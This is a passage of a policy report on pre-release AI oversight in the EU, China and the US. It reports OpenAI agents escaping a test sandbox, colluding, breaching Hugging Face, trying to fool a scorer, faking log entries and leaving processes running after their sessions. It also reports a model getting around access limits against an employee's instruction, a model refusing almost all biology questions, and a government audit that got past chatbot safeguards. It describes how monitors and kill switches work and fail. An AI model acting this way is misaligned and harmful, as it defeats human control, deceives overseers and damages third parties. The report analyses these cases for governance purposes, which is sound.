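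Another exemption, in Article 2(6), covers AI developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow, and the wording supports that reading. A general-purpose model that is later sold, or that also helps the developer's legal department, is unlikely to meet that test.

Geography is a bigger obstacle, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service for a company's own use refers to use "in the Union", while OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their work in the United States. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if European staff use the system's output, such as research results. That could cover some internal work, but a test run entirely on American computers would be harder to cover. Pistillo accepts that whether the Act covers internal deployment remains an open question.

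If the exemption is read broadly, officials would have no power over accidents during testing, even when they damage a European company. A narrow reading might discourage developers from running demanding tests of dangerous abilities or from reporting what went wrong. The Commission could reduce this risk by punishing poor containment and late reporting, and by treating an early, honest report as a reason for leniency.

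### Complaints about burden and delay

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, PPC Land reported, arguing that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went beyond what the Act requires. CSET supports the Code's safety chapter but acknowledges that it goes far beyond current industry practice. CSET says that in return for the added burden, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

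Those benefits also put pressure on companies to sign. The Commission expects a developer outside the Code to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code one by one. Such a developer may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials know less about how it works. But a company with a good safety system of its own could still have to do more paperwork than a signatory with a worse one.

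Complaints about delay have less force against the EU than against a licensing system. The Center for Data Innovation, for example, assumes that a product has to wait for a regulator when it draws a comparison with aircraft certification. Under the AI Act, a normal launch waits only for the developer to finish its tests and write its report, much of which a careful developer would do anyway. Legal doubt could still slow companies down. A developer that can't tell whether the Act covers its internal tests may run them outside Europe or delay its European release.

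The European Commission has made some concessions to companies new to the rules. Developers releasing their first systemic-risk model after August 2025 could ask for particular consideration so that they could still launch on time. Developers don't have to retrain older models if that would be impossible or disproportionately costly. These concessions matter most to smaller developers, which can't spread the cost of compliance over as many customers.

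The AI Office has also had trouble finding people who can judge the reports it receives. In September 2025 it had more than 125 staff to carry out well over 100 responsibilities, but no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading developers could earn millions. Staff must be EU citizens, and hiring takes months. The Commission said before August 2026 that it had built up the skills needed to use its new powers, but it would still struggle to outbid the companies it supervises. If the Office relies on those companies' staff to explain the models, it risks the same mild capture as the American testing centre, despite its much stronger legal powers.

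## Approval before release in China and in proposed US laws

China already requires companies to file generative AI services with the government before offering them to the public, a pre-release requirement of the kind some American legislators want. But Chinese officials mainly check for politically unacceptable content, and the national standard for these services includes no test for help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Two proposals in the US Congress would impose binding duties on developers, but neither has become law, and neither clearly lets officials block a model for doing badly on a test.

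### How a service gets approved in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reports that this generally covers every chatbot and image generator open to the public. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 who had guided companies through the process:

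1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. If the product is for the public, the company also files a report on its own security assessment, its rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It creates test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. Some lawyers said the regulator hires outside agencies to do this.
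4. If officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. Once officials are satisfied, the regulator adds the service to a public list.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang described it as registration, while Matt Sheehan argued that officials had turned it into licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan. Under China's earlier rules for recommendation algorithms, a company could file up to ten working days after launch, but it cannot launch a chatbot until officials accept its filing.

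In China, approval usually takes two to five months for a model that a company has trained or fine-tuned, and two to three months for a service that uses an existing model unchanged, according to *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 filings. Review starts only after the company has finished the model, so the full approval time delays the launch.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that call an already filed model had completed a simpler local registration. The national total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator has therefore added about 50 services a month this year, up from 37 a month in 2025. Foreign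 companies also file. In November, Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) linked to a report that Apple's AI service had completed its filing for tablets and laptops.

These figures count services, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that they don't equal the number of models or companies. They are also a poor measure of how strict the review is, because the regulator publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may keep doing this for a long time without ever receiving a refusal.

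The largest gap concerns new versions. Qian found that companies file a model family once and rarely refile when they update it, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share one entry. A review of dual-use abilities would have to cover each new version, because it may be able to do something dangerous that the old one could not. The system also does not cover internal corporate use, military research or overseas operations.

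### The questions and the pass marks

The national standard for these assessments, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values", including separatism, terrorism, pornography and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

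Companies write the test questions themselves and should update them at least once a month. The standard sets these minimums:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of all 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of them in each check |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
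| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Other governments could learn from the limit on wrongful refusals. Executive Order 14409 sets no such limit, and Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. A 5% limit on refusing ordinary biology questions would have ruled that out. In China, however, the limit also serves political control. The questions a model must answer cover the country's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot can't comply by declining to discuss them and has to give an acceptable answer.

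The pass marks are averages across all the risks, so they work better for common, minor faults than for rare, severe ones. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on one type of risk, the minimum for the political and discrimination categories. A model that fails all 50 and passes everything else scores 97.5%. The refusal test has the same weakness. It requires only 20 questions on each of 17 risks, so a model could answer all 20 on one risk instead of refusing and still refuse 96% of the bank. An average would be a poor test for weapons, where a single complete failure could matter more than hundreds of good answers on other subjects.

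The firms under review helped write the standard. Its drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, alongside universities, state bodies and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Developers know what is practical to measure, but they have an interest in tests that they can pass and that smaller competitors find expensive. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) questions how closely Chinese companies will follow such standards while rushing out new models.

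### Political content and dangerous abilities

The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons. Instructions for an attack could fall under a general category, such as endangering national security, but the standard doesn't require any questions about them. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document on which the standard is based, told providers to watch for malware, for biological and chemical weapons, and for AI that might deceive people or copy itself. It required no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the warning.

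The tests also check only how a model answers a list of questions. They don't measure what it could do with its refusals switched off and hacking tools available, so a model that is excellent at breaking into networks could pass easily.

In May, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour (The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. In July, Chen reported that authorities were building a safety benchmark, though the concerns it was meant to address included data leaks and false answers (*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026). None of these measures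 is yet known to require a model to pass a cyber or biological test before release.

Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* concludes that control of information is the government's top priority and that providers have lighter duties before release for other risks. The political rules show how much power an approval requirement gives to whoever chooses the test. The standard calls for companies to maintain at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update them every week, and a company that wants to launch has a strong reason to comply. The missing tests show that a state can have this power without using it against the most severe harms. A legislature that wants approval before release to cover dual-use abilities should therefore name those abilities in the law, so that officials can't choose to test for something more convenient instead.

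### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the most demanding American proposal on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same as the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. This requirement would stop the secretary from unilaterally extending the law to small companies, but it would also make an outdated threshold slow to replace.

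Section 3 defines a covered developer as anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commerce. The definition includes a company that has only started a training run, and probably one that heavily modifies another developer's open model. Releasing a model means giving anyone outside the developer access to it, so publishing the weights counts as a release.

Section 4 requires developers to take part in a testing programme and give the energy secretary whatever is needed for it, which may include the code, training data and weights. Nobody may release a covered system without meeting these duties. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no upper limit. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum fine would have little effect on it, but it could bankrupt a start-up within weeks.

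The bill therefore requires a developer to take part before release but doesn't require its model to pass any test, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had performed alarmingly. But the bill doesn't define what taking part involves or set a deadline for the tests. Officials could argue that a developer hasn't finished taking part until testing is finished, and they could keep asking for more material, which could delay even a harmless model for months.

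Section 5 gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up the programme. The programme would run classified tests, attack models with methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks officials expect in real use, and give each developer a formal report. Where feasible, it would also arrange independent assessments. The department is a sensible place for such tests because it has nuclear weapons laboratories.

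The tests would estimate the chance of an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary and threats to critical infrastructure, but also "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. Testers can examine whether a model helps with an attack on a power grid, but they have no comparable way to test an unreleased model for its effect on the labour market. Such a vague category would also give officials a reason to object to almost any powerful model.

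Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation. The blog Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money. It calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme and predicts that it would certainly grow into active regulation. The required plan for permanent oversight lends that prediction some support.

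LegisLetter's *S. 2938* records no action since the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still lists it as under deliberation. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### The Great American AI Act and the new Congress

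Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It relies on audits and disclosure more than on government testing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists these provisions:

- The Commerce Department's testing centre would have a basis in statute and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its reported budget. It would evaluate AI systems and could pay technical experts more than normal government salaries.
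- Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. A report on each new frontier model, including its risk assessments, would be due by the day of release.
- These large developers would also have to hire auditors licensed by the centre. The auditors would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.
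- Violations of the disclosure rules could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to order compliance.
- The Energy Department and NIST would set up shared facilities for testing AI systems.

The summary mentions no requirement for developers to give the government a model before release, and no power for the centre to block its release. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) also finds it unclear what would happen after an audit found problems. The centre could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. Trahan's office has signalled that it may fix this.

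Licensing the auditors is still a useful idea. Bullock warns that when developers choose and pay their own auditors, as under an Illinois law, auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The draft would let the centre set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licence of an auditor that had lost its independence. Political pressure on the centre could then reach the auditors too, which would make the centre's independence even more important.

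Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework so far but opposes passing it as written, because for three years it would override state laws on the development of AI models. Supporters answer that one national standard would suit innovation better than differing state laws, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft fell short. The sponsors meant the draft to attract comments before they introduced a bill, and they had not yet introduced one when Bullock wrote in July.

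In June 2026, Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. This proposal, which is not a bill, goes further than either text. Anthropic might gain from it commercially, because a large developer can afford a licensing process better than most of its competitors can. But the suspension of Anthropic's own models that month also gave it reason to want clear rules.

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in the new Congress, may act next. MeriTalk (2026) reported in November that, after government investigators got around the safeguards of four popular chatbots, Hassan said one of the committee's first hearings would examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. She also wants Congress to pass legislation quickly, but she did not mention mandatory testing in the reported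 statement. Even after a hearing, the sponsors of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have to reintroduce it.

### Would a licence work better?

Developers can refuse a voluntary review, and they have more reason to refuse the more they have to hide. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether safety and security risks now justify mandatory testing of some models before release. Bullock argues that government expertise takes far longer than a few months to build, so Congress should start before an emergency requires it.

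Delay is the most serious objection to requiring approval before release. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". China's reviews take two to five months, which would be too long for frontier models. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. If so, defenders might receive an American model after a five-month review at about the time attackers could download a comparable open-weight one.

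China's AI industry has grown quickly even though the country requires approval before release, so such a requirement doesn't have to stop an industry. But Chinese developers mostly face the full review once for each model family. A review that tested every important new version would take them much more time.

A licence would probably favour large firms somewhat. Tests, lawyers and secure facilities cost roughly the same regardless of a developer's revenue, and large companies are more likely to help write the standards. The American draft limits this effect with its revenue threshold of $500 million, but a small company could then train or modify a dangerous model and escape the audits. China's simpler registration for applications built on a filed model also helps small companies, though it gives them a reason to build on a large developer's model instead of training their own.

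Foreign and open-weight models are harder to regulate. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers open releases and may also apply to a Chinese developer that offers a model to Americans. But the United States would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, and a fine would not undo the release of published weights. China's approval requirement doesn't solve this for other countries because it doesn't cover overseas operations. A strict American licence could also push defenders towards foreign models. The Standard reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

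This weakens the case for a licence but does not defeat it. The most capable models are still closed, and their developers are mostly American, so a licence requirement would cover the models that reach a dangerous ability first. It would give people months to prepare, and legislators should weigh that benefit against the drawbacks of delaying release. A licence would be much harder to defend if it were based on the assumption that it could keep an ability out of circulation permanently.

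The fear of political misuse is justified, since China openly uses its approval process for political control. But in the United States, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the suspension of Fable 5 already had much of the effect that critics fear from a licence, despite the clause against licensing in Executive Order 14409. Bullock criticises the suspension as improvised and lacking due process. A licensing law would add a permanent power that a future administration could abuse. It could also replace some of this improvisation with rules that a court can enforce, but only if Congress limited the government's existing powers too. Otherwise a developer could pass the review and still receive an export-control letter.

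### Deadlines, criteria, appeals and expiry

Carvao, who supports narrow and fast testing, wants Congress to define which models and risks a review covers, protect trade secrets, set time limits and require some public reporting. Carvao also warns against a review without clear standards, a right of appeal or protection from political interference.

A review deadline needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval could let a dangerous model through because an understaffed agency fell behind, while automatic refusal could let the same agency block a useful model without giving a reason. Approval is probably the better default for most models, as in De Mooy's proposal for the American framework, with one short extension if testers have found a specific danger. Time spent on follow-up questions should also count toward the deadline, or officials could extend the review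 indefinitely, as China's repeated rounds allow.

Published criteria would help small developers most, because large ones can afford to hire former officials to tell them what the reviewers want. China's standard shows that a government can publish pass marks without publishing the test questions. However, CSET notes that the Chinese standards body has often withheld the full text of new standards for months. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the tests would be classified, and the bill does not require officials to publish their criteria.

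A Chinese company that keeps adjusting its model never receives a refusal it could appeal, so a good law would require officials to approve or reject a model in writing. Appeals would also have to be quick, since a model may be obsolete if the company takes a year to win in court. A small panel of judges or technical experts with security clearances could hear both sides within days, though it would need enough independence to overrule the agency.

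A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, which guards against a review that outlives its purpose. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years, which is very long in a field where a model can be out of date within months. But the section that bars developers from releasing a model without taking part has no expiry date of its own. A court would presumably not punish a developer for missing a programme that no longer existed, but Congress could remove the doubt by ending both on the same day.

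## Harm before and after the pre-release review

Most of the reviews described so far, whether voluntary or compulsory, take place shortly before a model's release. They can miss harm a model does earlier, while its developer is testing it or using it internally, and misuse discovered only after release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. In the spring of that year, US government investigators obtained usable attack plans from four chatbots already on the market.

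### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag" as proof. OpenAI runs such tests partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It intended to isolate these agents from one another and from the internet.

About 1,200 of the AI agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. In less than a week, the agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. They got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's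 servers by combining previously unknown software flaws with login details left exposed online.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also attacked OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

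METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, although news reports usually described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it and to fail them for cheating, so they spent most of their effort trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their flags without the attack, which did not improve their scores.

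Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the specified way. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and stayed out of it. But of 533 agents that were already in contact when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

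METR's count of the agents involved is more reliable than its account of their motive, because a simple search of the records identified most of them. To study the agents' reasoning, METR had to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. It gave most of this work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that these agents had misled it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes how much of their reasoning concerned the scorer.

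### A model that was never going on sale

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol went on general sale on 9 July, when its restricted preview ended. Shortly before the attack, officials were deciding which customers could have Sol, but their process did not cover the research model. Executive Order 14409 lets a developer submit a model that is still under development, but its timetable counts back from a release to trusted partners, and no such release was planned for the research model. In Europe, lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

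Even a thorough review of the version of Sol that customers received would have given officials little warning. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Testers often remove such protections to measure a model's abilities better, but the model is most likely to cause an accident without them.

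OpenAI had several warnings. An agent left the first unauthorised note for other agents on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages and others reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The people in charge of the repair did not understand what the agents had been doing, and testing then resumed.

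Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were the intruders until 20 July.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not applied them to these tests. Its rules at the time help explain why. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, but required them during development only for models that reached "Critical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covered models in external use and only some internal risks.

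Ordinary work by employees can also expose problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model that can work on one problem for very long periods. An employee told it to post a result only on Slack, which the company uses for messaging. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then let a limited group of staff use the model again.

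This is a good argument for giving a model to a few employees before everyone else, much as trusted partners should get it before the public. But even limited internal access carries risks. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers often work with versions that have no guardrails, which a malicious insider could use for an attack. An insider could also help a foreign government steal the weights. And a model that writes much of a developer's code could quietly distort the experiments that shape its successor.

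### Four chatbots that were already on sale

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. It published the results in November as *Artificial Intelligence*. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform refused some requests or removed information, but investigators got usable plans from all four in under 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk.

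GAO checked the attack plans through research, site visits and outside experts, and judged them "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that the plans contained errors, such as inaccurate maps.

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. According to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* adds that Anthropic asked for enough detail to reproduce them. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it moderates accounts according to risk, and that the paid American accounts GAO used were a lower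 risk than free or foreign ones.

OpenAI objected that GAO had not clearly separated ChatGPT's contributions from what the investigators added. It also ran the requests behind 325 of the responses through its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a real attacker would change tactics after a refusal, and replaying old requests doesn't test for that.

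Anthropic's most important objection, reported in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), was that GAO had no baseline. Without a comparison group that planned the same attacks using ordinary web searches, nobody can say how much uplift the chatbots gave. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. It also accepted several other limits:

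- The results describe the versions available in spring 2026.
- There were too few trials for statistical significance.
- The platforms had different scenarios, so the results can't show which was safest.
- GAO judged whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed, and did not test every instruction.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the audit, said that a terrorist could log on and have "a concrete playbook" within 12 hours. Her claim goes further than the evidence. GAO's investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, so a novice might take longer or fail.

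Still, a single success proves that a safeguard can fail, so the small number of trials matters less here than it would for estimating how often safeguards fail. The tests show that all four companies released products that a determined user could misuse. They don't show whether pre-release testers missed the weaknesses, or found them and the companies accepted the risk. The second explanation is quite possible, given UK AISI's record of getting past every system's safeguards.

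The tests also provide little evidence about the government's own pre-release reviews, because both scenarios involved physical attacks. Such attacks fall outside the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 and the main work of the Commerce Department's testing centre, so a model could do well in both reviews and still help someone plan a bombing.

### Monitoring and retesting after release

GAO's investigators used ordinary accounts, so they could also see how companies responded to a suspicious customer. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, though GAO couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. Such responses are hard to test before release because the model has no real customers yet.

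One company told GAO that its model gave harmless answers to about a third of more than 300 requests, refused a third and offered safer alternatives to the rest. Kevin Walsh of GAO remarked that this was almost showing off the safeguards. The model had still refused about 100 requests during tests on a single kind of attack. Account monitoring should be able to detect that pattern, even if many of the requests look innocent on their own. OpenAI found the same problem with agents, since a long-running model could take a series of acceptable-looking steps towards a result that nobody would have approved. Its newer monitors therefore examine the whole sequence and can pause it.

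Monitoring can't replace new tests when the model changes. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report when further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The second rule is more useful because a model's successor could easily come out before the six-month review. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

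GAO's results were about half a year old when it published them. If it repeated the tests every few months, it could check whether the improvements companies describe are real. It would need new requests each time, since a developer can find the old ones in its records and block only those.

Companies also need to report incidents that occur before release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached real organisations during tests. METR wants AI companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A good log might have helped OpenAI in early July, when one team knew about the agents' messages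 but the people repairing the damage did not. Companies can only report incidents that somebody notices, so monitoring has to come first.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published a scheme that makes release the last of three stages instead of the only one that matters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage:

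1. **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in sealed-off environments. It can't yet count on the model to behave well, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Frontier training has no live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find weak points.
2. **Staff use.** Employees use the model for practical work. They can give it access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Protection now depends more on how well training has shaped the model's behaviour and on controls in the software around it.
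3. **Release.** The model becomes available to outside customers, and OpenAI continues to monitor most of its use.

Each review assesses whether the protections are strong enough for the model's capabilities and the access it is about to get. OpenAI appears willing to withhold a model when they are not. This autumn it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

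The review before staff use would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI has a separate rule for that stage, which now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead. A good one for ExploitGym would have had to explain what would happen if an agent found a new flaw in the test environment. In July, OpenAI had no monitoring on those tests that could have caught an agent doing this.

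OpenAI began extending its monitoring in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated systems that examine a model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use. These systems add an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the work they monitor. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

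OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the records of the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitors catch this kind of behaviour, so the replay doesn't show how they would handle something new.

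On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, yet the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". On its face, the 30-minute rule from August should have settled that question. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

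OpenAI now has a central system, Control Room, that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, no research job can get any output. The system shortens the delay between deciding to stop a job and cutting off its output, but in September most of the lost time was spent reaching the decision. Stopping the model also may not stop everything it has started. In July, some agents left behind small programs that sent information to other agents after their own runs had ended.

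Monitors also depend on records that agents can tamper with. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although all the fakes it found were small experiments. The agents did not seem to be trying to disguise their written reasoning, which is a large part of why OpenAI's monitors can catch this behaviour. If later models learn to leave their intentions out of that reasoning, the same monitors will miss more of it. OpenAI says it measures how readable its models' behaviour is during training and before deployment.

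### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model internally for capabilities research, the work of making AI more capable. The wait is an experiment, and no law requires it.

The case for a delay at this point is that a flaw in a model can spread. Transformer reports that Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code in June. If staff immediately use a careless or deceptive new model to develop the next one, they may build on bad results before anyone notices the problem. Waiting gives them a chance to study the model while it can do less damage to later research.

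OpenAI's experience suggests that a problem can appear within two weeks, but that a company may need longer to understand it. The first unauthorised message came on 12 May and the first unintended internet access on 26 May, 14 days later. A team noticed something was wrong at about that time, but OpenAI did not grasp how serious it was until July. A fixed waiting period is therefore most useful if staff run tests during it and if it is extended when a result is unexplained.

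The wait also covers only one use of a new model. By itself, it would not stop an accident during other work by staff or during a safety test, which is how the Hugging Face break-in happened. Anthropic also goes without research help from its best model for two weeks each time, while competitors are free to use theirs at once, so it has a reason to shorten the wait or drop it if the race gets closer. As with OpenAI's reviews, the developer decides whether its own model is ready, using evidence that outsiders mostly can't see.

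## Overseers inside companies

Embedded oversight places people from another organisation on a developer's premises, or gives them standing access to its systems, so that they can see more of the developer's evidence. Until 2026, outside testers mostly saw a model shortly before its launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that independent groups have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4 for abilities such as hacking and deception. Pre-launch testing would miss a research model that never goes on sale, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

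Four conditions largely determine how much an embedded overseer can achieve:

- standing access to systems and staff, so that nobody has to negotiate each visit or interview;
- a right to see internal results, including the unflattering ones;
- a reporting line outside the company, so that managers can't bury a warning;
- protection from dismissal, both for overseers and for employees who talk to them.

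An overseer who has all four may still lack the power to stop work. Older inspection systems usually give that power to an agency rather than to the person on site.

### Four layers and no officials

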